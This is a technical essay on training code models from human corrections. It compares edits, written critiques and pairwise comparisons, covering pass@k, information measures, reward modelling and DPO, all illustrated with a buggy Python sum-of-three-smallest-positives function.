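# Code edits, written critiques and pairwise comparisons as human corrections for code models

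## Three ways to record one human judgement of a program

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Developers improve code models partly by training them on human corrections. A person reviewing the model's code can fix it, write down what is wrong with it, or mark which of two versions is better. These corrections differ in the information they contain and how long they take to make, and it isn't obvious which kind to collect when the budget covers only a few dozen or a few hundred.

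### A function with one missing condition

A small example makes the differences concrete. It comes from Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, the paper that brought imitation learning from language feedback (ILF, a way of training on written critiques) to code. The prompt asks for a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. It includes one worked case: for the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7] the answer should be 37. The faulty program is this:

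```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The function sorts the list and adds the first three entries without checking that they are positive. On the list in the prompt, it correctly returns 7 + 10 + 20 = 37. On [-5, 0, 1, 2, 3], it adds -5, 0 and 1 and returns -4, but the right answer is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

### What a code model is, and what fine-tuning changes

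Formally, a code model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols), given a prompt. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $t$ for the prompt and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens of a program $x$. Then

$$\pi_\theta(x \mid t) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(x_i \mid t, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

To generate a program, the software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different programs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the function's first line and the name `lst`, the model assigns probability 0.9 to `.sort` and 0.02 to an equals sign, which would begin a line that filters the list. The model will write the faulty function most of the time, even though it could also write a correct one.

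Fine-tuning is further training that changes $\theta$. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers choose a target program for each prompt and adjust the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid t, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A target token with probability 0.02 adds 3.9 to this sum and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1, so the loss comes mostly from tokens to which the model gave low probability. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one task also affects others. This wider effect is the purpose of training on corrections, but it is also how training can do damage.

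Fine-tuning datasets vary widely in size. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models on 100 billion tokens of public Python to make Codex. On their benchmark HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, the 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none with a single attempt per problem and Codex solved 28.8%. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned on 374 short problems for 100 steps and gained about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. So few problems probably taught the models little new Python, and instead shifted probability towards programs they could already write some of the time. We should hope for roughly the same effect from a few hundred corrections.

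### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test runs code on a known input and checks the result against the expected one. For the example function, a useful test would be `assert sum_three_smallest_nums([-5, 0, 1, 2, 3]) == 6`. Researchers usually count a program as correct if it passes every test that comes with its task. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average. The ILF paper uses Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a benchmark by Austin and colleagues that has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each.

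The alternative, measuring how closely a program matches a reference solution, works badly, and the example shows why. w3resource's *Python* exercise page sets the same task under the same function name and solves it in a single line that filters, sorts and sums. That solution behaves correctly on both lists above but shares hardly any text with the sort-then-sum version, while the faulty function is only one line away from a correct one. Mark Chen and colleagues found the same problem with BLEU, a standard score of textual overlap. On Codex's samples, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

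Tests catch only the faults they happen to exercise. The w3resource page tries its function on three lists, and the faulty function fails only on the third, [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5], where it returns 3 instead of 6. If the test suite contained only the first two lists, the function would count as correct. This happens in real benchmarks too. The extended HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) has about 764 tests per problem, and these reject programs that passed the original tests. Some tests are wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives an MBPP case in which the expected answer is itself an error. Tests can also leak, because MBPP's prompts normally include them, as *PaT* (2026) notes. Angelica Chen and colleagues put one test in the prompt and kept the others for scoring.

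The usual summary score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests of a task. The evaluator draws $n \geq k$ programs for each task, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ programs that contain no correct one. If a model writes ten programs for the three-lowest-numbers task and three of them filter the list correctly, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. The formula counts groups because, as Mark Chen and colleagues show, the shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.3)^5$, which gives 0.83, is biased. A benchmark score is the average of these values over the benchmark's tasks.

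A model can have a high pass@k at large $k$ and still be nearly useless on a single try. In one of the Codex paper's examples, a single sample passes with probability 0.005, but a hundred independent samples would include a correct one about 39% of the time. For someone who wants one working completion, pass@1 is the relevant measure.

Even pass@1 depends on how the evaluator samples. Temperature controls how often sampling strays from the likeliest tokens. For a 679-million-parameter Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The ILF paper reports pass@1 at temperature 0.8, which probably understates what its models could score at a lower temperature. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 with no randomness, on the extended HumanEval. Gains within one paper are fairly safe to interpret, but pass@1 levels from different papers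 often aren't comparable.

### The same judgement as an edit, a critique and a comparison

Suppose a person has noticed that the example function ignores the condition on sign.

An edit is the model's code as changed by a person, kept together with the original. Here the person inserts one line before the sort:

```python
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

The edited function runs, and a developer can use it as a training target straight away. But the edit doesn't record the person's reason for making it. The inserted line would look the same whether the person was following the word "positive" in the task or had some unrelated dislike of negative numbers. The line also has a side effect that the person may never have thought about. The faulty function sorts the caller's own list in place, while the edited one sorts a copy and leaves the original unchanged. The edit doesn't show which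 of these changes mattered to the person. The untouched lines are ambiguous too. If the list has only two positive numbers, the edited function returns their sum without an error, and the person may have accepted that or may not have considered it.

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of code and, usually, how to fix it. The critique in the ILF paper says that the code sums the three smallest numbers rather than the three smallest positive ones, and adds, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." This explains the error and covers the boundary case that a careless fix (`x >= 0`) would get wrong, but it doesn't supply the corrected code. Filtering before sorting, using w3resource's single line, or looping through the sorted list and skipping entries would all satisfy the critique. In ILF, choosing among such options is the job of a refiner, a model that turns faulty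 code plus a critique into a new version called a refinement. A refinement can fail to follow the critique, and it can also pass the tests without using the critique.

The boundary between a critique and an edit depends partly on the instructions. Angelica Chen and colleagues asked for critiques of one to four sentences that covered both the fault and how to fix it. Critiques could name variables and methods but could not include whole lines of code. Without the ban on whole lines, a critique could contain the edit itself.

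A pairwise comparison records a person's judgement of which of two programs for the same task is better. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses the common notation, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. In the example, the fixed function is $y_w$ and the faulty one is $y_l$. The comparison doesn't record where the fault is or what kind it is. A rater who preferred the fixed version for a different reason would leave the same record. For example, annotators of code for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons that includes coding prompts, also had to weigh whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about numerical ratings, that a low rating for correctness may not reveal where the mistake is, especially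 in a long response.

A rater can also choose between two programs in a comparison without noticing the bug. A rater who runs only the list in the prompt gets 37 from both versions and sees no difference between them. If the comparison requires a choice, the rater may well pick the faulty function because it is shorter. Edits and critiques mostly avoid this problem because the writer has to notice that the condition is missing before adding it or pointing it out.

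Edits and critiques can easily be converted into comparisons, but not the other way around. An edit and its original make a comparison, provided that the edit is an improvement. A good enough refiner can use a critique to improve the program, and the two versions then make a comparison. Nobody can recover the critique from a comparison alone. If both programs are wrong, as can easily happen when two models each supply one, the comparison also doesn't contain a correct program to train on.

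Corrections in actual datasets are messier than this example, which has one fault and a one-line fix. Human critiques in the ILF data average 69 words, and a sample of 50 addressed 1.8 bugs each on average. The ILF researchers kept the fixes small by having annotators choose a failing program that looked easy to repair and change as little as possible. They also discarded any fix whose edit distance from the original reached half the length of the longer program. In Wang and colleagues' data, edits to coding responses added an average of 782 characters to originals of about 2,240, which the researchers attribute to extra comments, explanations and edge cases. The editors also worked from critiques that other people had written, so their edits are not independent judgements of the same code.

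### Number, minutes and tokens

Whether one form of correction beats another depends on what the experimenter holds equal, which could be the number of judgements, the time people spend, or the amount of text the model trains on.

Testing the three forms with equal numbers of items favours whichever form holds the most information per item, because it ignores the fact that an edit takes longer than a click. Testing them with equal amounts of annotator time accounts for this. If (again with invented figures) a comparison takes one minute, a critique five and an edit ten, two hours of work produce 120 comparisons, 24 critiques or 12 edits. The form that does best with equal numbers of items could easily do worse than another with equal time.

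The number of judgements also depends on which critiques are counted. The ILF paper reports 122 critiques, of which 44 were used to train the refiner and 78 led to the programs on which the final model trained. But the researchers ran the refiner on 128 tasks with critiques, and for about 50 of those it never produced a program that passed the tests. Including the critiques people wrote for those tasks brings the total to 172. The reported average of 27 minutes per sample covers both the critique and the human-written fix, so it doesn't show how long either one took.

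Training tokens are the text that enters the loss. An edit used for SFT contributes the tokens of one corrected program, whereas a comparison typically contributes those of two. A single critique can produce many refinements, and so a lot of training text, with no further human effort. Holding tokens equal helps show whether a form wins merely because it generates more text. Tokens seem the least important of the three budgets here, because fine-tuning on a few hundred short programs costs little compared with paying people who can judge code.

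The most effective form of correction is the one that most improves a code model's performance on new tasks without the human present. The improvement is pass@1 after training minus pass@1 before, measured on tasks that none of the corrections touched, with prompts that contain no critique. Fixing `sum_three_smallest_nums` itself therefore doesn't count, but getting a different function right because the model now checks conditions like "positive" does.

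This excludes improvements that last only for one conversation, which are easy to obtain. Austin and colleagues let people give a model short hints in conversation, and the share of tasks solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns. The model's weights stayed the same, so the next user to bring one of those tasks without hints would not benefit from the earlier ones.

The difference between the training and test tasks also matters. Angelica Chen and colleagues trained and tested on different MBPP tasks, so they measured transfer between similar exercises, not transfer to, say, work in a large codebase. Their test set of 100 tasks is also small. At a pass@1 of around 30%, the choice of tasks alone can contribute a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points. Scoring both models on the same tasks cancels some of that noise, but a three-point gap between two training methods would still be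 weak evidence that one is better.

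## How much information a comparison, an edit and a critique can carry

Counting bits is one way to compare the three forms of correction before training a model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, and $n$ bits can single out one of $2^n$ equally likely possibilities. Here, the possibilities are the different things a person might want from the code.

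### Comparisons by fallible annotators

A pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, so even an error-free one carries at most one bit on average. It carries less if the answer was predictable. If a developer was already 90% sure that the annotator would prefer the program with the extra filter, the answer carries 0.47 bit on average. Allowing ties raises the maximum to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

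Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose one of the two programs really is better, each was equally likely to be that one, and the annotator picks it with probability $p$. The comparison then carries $1 - H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is a full bit when $p = 1$ and nothing when $p = 0.5$, because the annotator is then guessing.

Researchers usually don't know $p$, but they can estimate it from how often two annotators agree. Suppose two annotators agree 70% of the time, a plausible rate for people judging long answers. If each is right with probability $p$ and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7$. This gives $p \approx 0.82$, and a comparison then carries about 0.31 bit. It takes a little over three such comparisons to carry as much information as one error-free comparison.

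These assumptions probably overstate how much information a comparison carries. The same 70% agreement could come from a mixture of easy and hard pairs. If every annotator gets the same 40% of pairs right and guesses at random on the rest, two annotators still agree 70% of the time, but each is right only 70% of the time. A developer who can't tell the easy pairs from the hard ones then gets about 0.12 bit from each comparison. Shared mistakes can also make agreement overstate accuracy, since two annotators who both miss the bug in `sum_three_smallest_nums` may agree on the faulty version.

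A hundred comparisons at 0.31 bit each add up to 31 bits, in principle enough to pick out one of two billion possibilities, but only if each comparison splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Comparing two programs sampled from a model often won't do that. For example, if both programs ignore the word "positive", the annotator's choice between them can't show that the annotator cares about it.

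### The surprise in an edit

An edit can turn a program into any other program, so the information it can carry has no such fixed limit. One measure of how much a particular edit $e$ could teach the model is its surprise, $-\log_2 \pi_\theta(e)$, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the edit's tokens, with logarithms in base 2.

The sum below is for the line that fixes the three-lowest-numbers function. The probabilities are invented, and the probability of the equals sign is still 0.02.

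| Text | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| `lst` | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| `=` | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| `[` | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| `x` | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| `for x in lst` | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| `if x` | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| `> 0]` | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Whole line | 0.0014 | 9.4 |

With these numbers, the model would write this exact line about once in 700 attempts. More than half of the surprise comes from the equals sign, where the corrected function departs from the `.sort` the model would normally write.

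The 9.4 bits are an upper bound on what the edit reveals about the person's intentions. If $w$ is what the person wants, the edit gives $\log_2 \frac{P(e \mid w)}{P(e)}$ bits of information about $w$. Because $P(e \mid w)$ can't exceed 1, this can't exceed $-\log_2 P(e)$. The two are equal only if everyone who wants $w$ would write exactly this edit, down to the variable names. That is false here, because someone who wants the same thing could have written `n` instead of `x`, given the filtered list a new name, or replaced the whole body with a single line.

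We can split the total to see how much this matters. Suppose all the correct versions of the function together have probability 0.05 under the model, and the rest of the function is nearly certain once the new line is in place. Learning that the program must be correct then gives $-\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.3$ bits. The other 5.1 bits distinguish this program from the other correct ones, and most of them reflect spelling or taste. A few could matter to the person, for instance if they dislike functions that reorder the caller's list.

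An edit's surprise also depends on the model. If a stronger model already filters the list half the time, the same correction might carry little more than one bit. Long edits have high total surprise almost regardless of their content, and much of the surprise in Wang and colleagues' long edits probably had little to do with errors. The figures for comparisons and edits are also only roughly comparable, because one bit is the most a comparison can carry on average over its possible answers, while 9.4 bits is the surprise of one particular edit.

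### What the person could have chosen instead

It is better to ask which programs a critique rules out than to count its surprise. Counting surprise would be even less useful here, because people can phrase a complaint in many ways.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper about teaching robots, gave a formalism that covers all three forms. They treat each piece of feedback as an option $c$ that a person picks from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$. The set can be explicit, like two robot movements on a screen, or implicit, like everything the person could have done instead. A grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, or to a probability distribution over behaviours. This step is necessary because people value behaviours, and a sentence has no reward of its own. The person then chooses with probability

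$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}.$$

Here $\xi$ is a behaviour, $r$ is the reward function the person has in mind, and $\beta$ is a rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and at very large $\beta$ they almost always take the best option. A learner with a prior belief about $r$ can update that belief with Bayes' rule after seeing the choice. For code, $\xi$ is a program and $r(\xi)$ is how good the person thinks it is.

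For a comparison, the choice set contains two programs, and each stands for itself. If the correct program has a value of 1 and the faulty one 0, the annotator who picks the correct program 82% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 1.5.

Jeon and colleagues' example of a correction is a person pushing a robot's arm during a movement. The choice set contains every push the person could have given, and the grounding function bends the original movement smoothly to fit the push. With code, the choice set would be every edit the person could have made, and grounding an edit would mean applying it. Under this interpretation, a person who inserts the `x > 0` filter has also rejected `x >= 0`, a filter that drops duplicates, and a check that raises an error when fewer than three positive numbers remain. Choosing one edit from so many could convey far more than one bit.

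But the person may never have thought of the error check. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit choice sets are risky because a learner that assumes the wrong set can infer the wrong reward. They also describe a more cautious interpretation, called "improvement", where the only options are the original behaviour and the improved one, which reduces an edit to a comparison.

For language, the choice set is the sentences that the person could have used. Each sentence $\lambda$ stands for a uniform distribution over $G(\lambda)$, the set of behaviours consistent with it. According to Angelica Chen and colleagues' critique of the three-lowest-numbers function, the code should disregard negatives and 0, so $G$ contains every program that does so, however it is written. If these are all the correct programs, whose combined probability is 0.05, the critique carries 4.3 bits. That is less than half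 the edit's total, but none of it specifies variable names. A vaguer critique, such as "wrong for some lists", would leave a larger $G$ and carry less information.

Interpreting language literally can leave too much in the set. A function that returns 0 for every list also disregards negatives. Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by never moving. Someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and the formula lets a learner infer this because it compares each sentence with the alternatives.

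Even a large choice set can fail to reveal some preferences. In their illustration, a robot crosses a grid with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths reveals that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. A correction has the same limitation, since every correction also ends at the goal. A demonstration, where the person shows a complete path from scratch, does reveal that the goal matters. Something similar should hold for code. If annotators may only make the smallest change that passes the tests, their edits can't reveal whether they would have preferred a different design.

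### When noise favours comparisons

Choosing from a larger set is always more informative if the chooser is perfect, but it may not be if the chooser is noisy, because a larger set can amplify the noise. Suppose the annotator with $\beta = 1.5$ chooses among 100 possible edits instead of two programs, with one edit worth 1 and the others worth 0. The formula gives the annotator only about a 4% chance of picking the good edit. A real programmer would do much better, since they can run the code and try again, so it would be a mistake to assume the same $\beta$ for edits and comparisons.

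Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this effect for demonstrations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people guiding an agent across a 10-by-10 grid with four tile colours, and the learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. Even when the simulated people were as rational in their comparisons as in their demonstrations, comparisons were more informative at low $\beta$ and demonstrations at higher $\beta$.

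They then constructed a smaller example to explain the reversal. It has $N$ issues that might matter to the person, with two possible preferences on each. Each issue has two extreme options, which are very good if they match the person's preference and very bad if they don't, and $2K$ conservative options with smaller gains and losses. A demonstrator can choose any option on any issue, while a comparison offers the two extreme options on one issue. In the case they plotted, the more informative form switched sharply from comparisons to demonstrations near $\beta = 1$.

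A noisy demonstrator often chooses a conservative option because there are so many of them, and that choice reveals little. A comparison removes those options, but the learner doesn't know which issue to ask about, so the comparison has only a 1-in-$N$ chance of addressing the one that matters. With a single issue and some conservative options, comparisons carry more information than demonstrations at every $\beta$.

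I wouldn't apply the threshold of 1 to code, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Since $\beta$ multiplies reward, doubling every reward in the example would halve the $\beta$ at which the switch happens. The toy example also involves no code, and demonstrators start from scratch, whereas editors start from a faulty program. The mechanism is more likely to transfer. If a program could be wrong in dozens of ways, two sampled versions will rarely isolate the one that matters, which favours edits. But well-chosen comparisons could be better if editors are careless and mostly tidy the code.

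Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Participants were close to optimal on comparisons, and estimating $\beta$ from their behaviour helped mainly with the demonstrations. The researchers did not model the time or effort each form of feedback takes, so their ranking is per judgement, not per minute.

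Jeon and colleagues earlier suggested that a learner should request whichever form of feedback has the highest expected information gain, and noted that the calculation could account for the human time each form takes. In their experiments, demonstrations worked best at the start and comparisons worked best later, for fine adjustment. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that this order may not hold in general.

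### Six types of feedback in simulated control tasks

A more direct test is to train on different types of feedback and measure the result. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated people in ten control environments: six locomotion tasks, one robot-manipulation task and three driving tasks.

The simulated people gave ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description assigned a score to a cluster of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference compared two clusters. Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, used it to train an agent, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

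Comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in one locomotion task, Swimmer. In three environments, agents trained on some feedback types matched the expert agents that the researchers used to simulate corrections and demonstrations. Descriptions were also fairly robust to added noise. But the researchers computed the descriptions directly from the true reward, and anything equivalent would be hard to get from real people.

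The researchers also reduced the amount of feedback, using three seeds per setting. Every type of feedback performed worse, but comparisons declined relatively little, while ratings and descriptions dropped noticeably. This result is the closest to the problem of having only a few corrections, but it is weak evidence because the researchers took the smaller samples from the full datasets without recomputing the rating scales or clusters. They caution that this may have affected ratings and descriptions in particular.

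In a preliminary experiment with four training runs in one environment, corrections were the worst type of feedback, and combinations of feedback types did better without them. I don't think we can infer much about human edits from this, because the simulation took comparisons directly from the true reward but took corrections from imperfect expert agents. Metz and colleagues also trained on each correction as a pair, with the corrected segment preferred to the original, so the reward model never learned which other corrections the expert had passed over.

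### Carried and extracted information

The way that experiment treats corrections shows why we need to separate the information a judgement carries from the information a training method extracts. A judgement carries whatever an ideal learner could infer from it about the person's wishes, and a training method extracts only the part that ends up in the model's weights. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a related tension, in which people benefit from expressive ways to give feedback but a learning agent needs input it can turn into updates.

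Training can extract at most the information a judgement carries about the person's wishes, and it can easily extract less. If a method seems to extract more, the extra must come from elsewhere, such as unit tests or a refiner's existing knowledge of Python. A pairwise loss, such as the one in direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats an edit only as a preference for one program over another, so the model learns at most one bit on average from the preference label. When the two programs differ only in the faulty line, that bit at least concerns the fault. Supervised fine-tuning uses every token of the edited program, including the person's variable names, but the program reflects the person's reasons for the edit only indirectly.

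What a learner gets from noisy judgements also depends on how it interprets them. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrators were short-sighted and gave too much weight to extreme rewards. When the learner assumed that the rationality parameter $\beta$ was 1, its average regret was 0.37, on a scale where 0 matches the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. Estimating $\beta$ from calibration data reduced the regret to 0.11. The researchers also found that overestimating people's rationality generally does more damage than underestimating it, because the learner puts too much trust in people's mistakes.

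*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract more information from each written message. It applied Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money, to problems including vehicle safety and indoor comfort. The language model reads everything the decision maker has written so far and labels many pairs of trial results according to which one that person would prefer. A statistical model learns from these labels and proposes the next trial. The method outperformed approaches that asked for comparisons directly, especially when feedback was scarce.

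In such a system, deriving more labels from a message does not add information from the person. If the message carries four bits, fifty labels derived from it still contain at most four bits from the person, and any other information in them comes from the language model. A single misreading could also produce many wrong labels. Kobalczyk and colleagues allow for noise in the labels, but errors that share a cause are harder to average out than independent ones.

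Converting written critiques into comparisons can also lose the complaint. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an experiment not specific to code, models revised responses with or without access to a user's feedback. The revisions made without it fixed the targeted problem less often, yet a language model acting as a pairwise judge preferred them in most settings. The exception was a smaller model working from synthetic feedback. If a developer used that judge to turn critiques into training pairs, many of the pairs would label the response written without the critique as the better one.

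## Training on pairwise comparisons of code

A pairwise comparison records which of two programs is better, but not which token a code model should write next. Developers therefore need a way to turn comparisons into changes in the model's token probabilities, and they commonly use one of two methods. They can train a separate reward model to score programs, then use the scores to steer the code model. Or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the code model directly on the comparisons.

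### Fitting a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt $t$ and a program $y$ and returns a number $r_\phi(t, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, describe the usual construction: take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single score. Comparisons contain no scores, so training needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one:

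$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid t) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(t, y_w) - r_\phi(t, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula for two options, with the rationality coefficient absorbed into the scores. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(t, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(t, y_w) - r_\phi(t, y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model scores the faulty `sum_three_smallest_nums` 0.5 higher than the fixed version, the pair adds 0.97 to the loss. Once the model scores the fixed version 1.5 higher, the pair adds 0.20. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses this loss to train its reward model for code on pairs of candidate solutions to the same problem.

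The predicted preference between two programs depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. The scores therefore have no zero point, and no particular score separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples $N$ programs and keeps the one with the highest score. The code model's weights stay the same, so every request requires $N$ generations. The gain depends on how well the reward model ranks programs. Suppose a code model solves a task 30% of the time and the developer samples two programs. Both are correct 9% of the time and exactly one is correct 42% of the time, so a reward model that picks the correct one with probability $q$ gives a success rate of $0.09 + 0.42q$. The success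 rate is 51% with a perfect reward model, but only 33% at $q = 0.58$.

Reinforcement learning puts the scores into the code model's weights. The code model writes programs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(t, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid t)\big].$$

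Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the code model before this training, and the second term penalizes moving away from it. This $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to human rationality. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the code model near the kinds of programs on which the reward model is accurate. With only a few hundred comparisons, the range of such programs is probably small.

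### The DPO loss and its first step

DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, which has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid t) = \frac{1}{Z(t)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(t, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z(t)$ is a sum over every possible program, which makes it too expensive to compute. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(t, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid t)} + \beta \log Z(t),$$

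and since $Z(t)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the gap between two programs. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry model, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid t)}\right)\right].$$

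The first step is easy to work out by hand. Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever the two programs contain. The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid t) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid t)\big],$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two $\beta$-scaled log ratios. At the start $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the step raises the log probability of the preferred program with weight 0.05 and lowers that of the rejected program with the same weight.

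In the earlier example, the fixed function is $y_w$ and the faulty one is $y_l$. Both bodies begin with `lst`. The fixed one continues with an equals sign, which had probability 0.02, and the faulty one with `.sort`, which had probability 0.9. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If we could adjust the scores at this position directly, a step of size 1 would raise the score for the equals sign by 0.05, lower the score for `.sort` by 0.05 and leave the others unchanged. The probability of the equals sign would rise from 0.02 to 0.022, and that of `.sort` would fall from 0.90 to 0.894. With everything else fixed, the loss would fall to 0.688. A real step changes weights that all positions share, so its effects are not limited to these two scores.

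The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ shrinks as the model learns the pair. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the language model can degenerate without it. But at $\beta = 0.1$ it shrinks slowly. By the time it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, the odds of the preferred program against the rejected one have grown $e^{10}$ times, or about 22,000. Repeated passes over a few dozen pairs could therefore change a code model a lot based on very little evidence.

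The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the fixed function becomes half as likely and the faulty one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, even though the model now writes the fixed function less often. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better pass@1.

### One label spread over two whole programs

The two programs in that example differ by a single line. Two independently sampled programs usually differ in much more. Suppose the annotator prefers this body to the faulty one:

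```python
    positives = []
    for n in lst:
        if n > 0:
            positives.append(n)
    positives.sort()
    return sum(positives[:3])
```

Only `if n > 0:` fixes the fault. But the log probability of a program is a sum over its tokens, and DPO multiplies the whole sum by the same weight. The update therefore also favours the name `positives`, the explicit loop and the call to `append`, and disfavours `lst.sort()`, which isn't a mistake in itself. The contributions of tokens before the first difference cancel exactly, because their contexts are identical. After it, even identical text appears in different contexts, so its contributions may not cancel. As in supervised fine-tuning, the update within each program is strongest on tokens to which the model gave low probability, and these may be part of the fix or just an unusual variable name.

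Many comparisons together can separate the differences that explain the preference from incidental ones. If the preferred programs consistently check signs but use loops only half the time, the training updates for and against loops roughly cancel. Thirty pairs may be too few for that to happen.

The number of differing lines depends on how the pairs are produced. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 human comparisons from each of three settings. The two candidates differed by a median of 5 lines for code completions, 9 for edits made on a user's instructions, and 123 for chat answers. One label therefore covers about 25 times as many differing lines in a typical chat comparison as in a typical completion comparison. Pairing a person's edit with the original code avoids much of this problem because the person usually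 leaves most of the program unchanged.

DPO also ignores whether the preferred program is correct. If both programs are wrong and the annotator prefers the one with a docstring, the first step raises that program's probability with a weight of 0.05, the same as for a correct program. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets people vote "both bad" as well as "tie", although its model rankings treat the two votes alike. A developer who has unit tests can run them on the preferred program before training.

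### How people compare code

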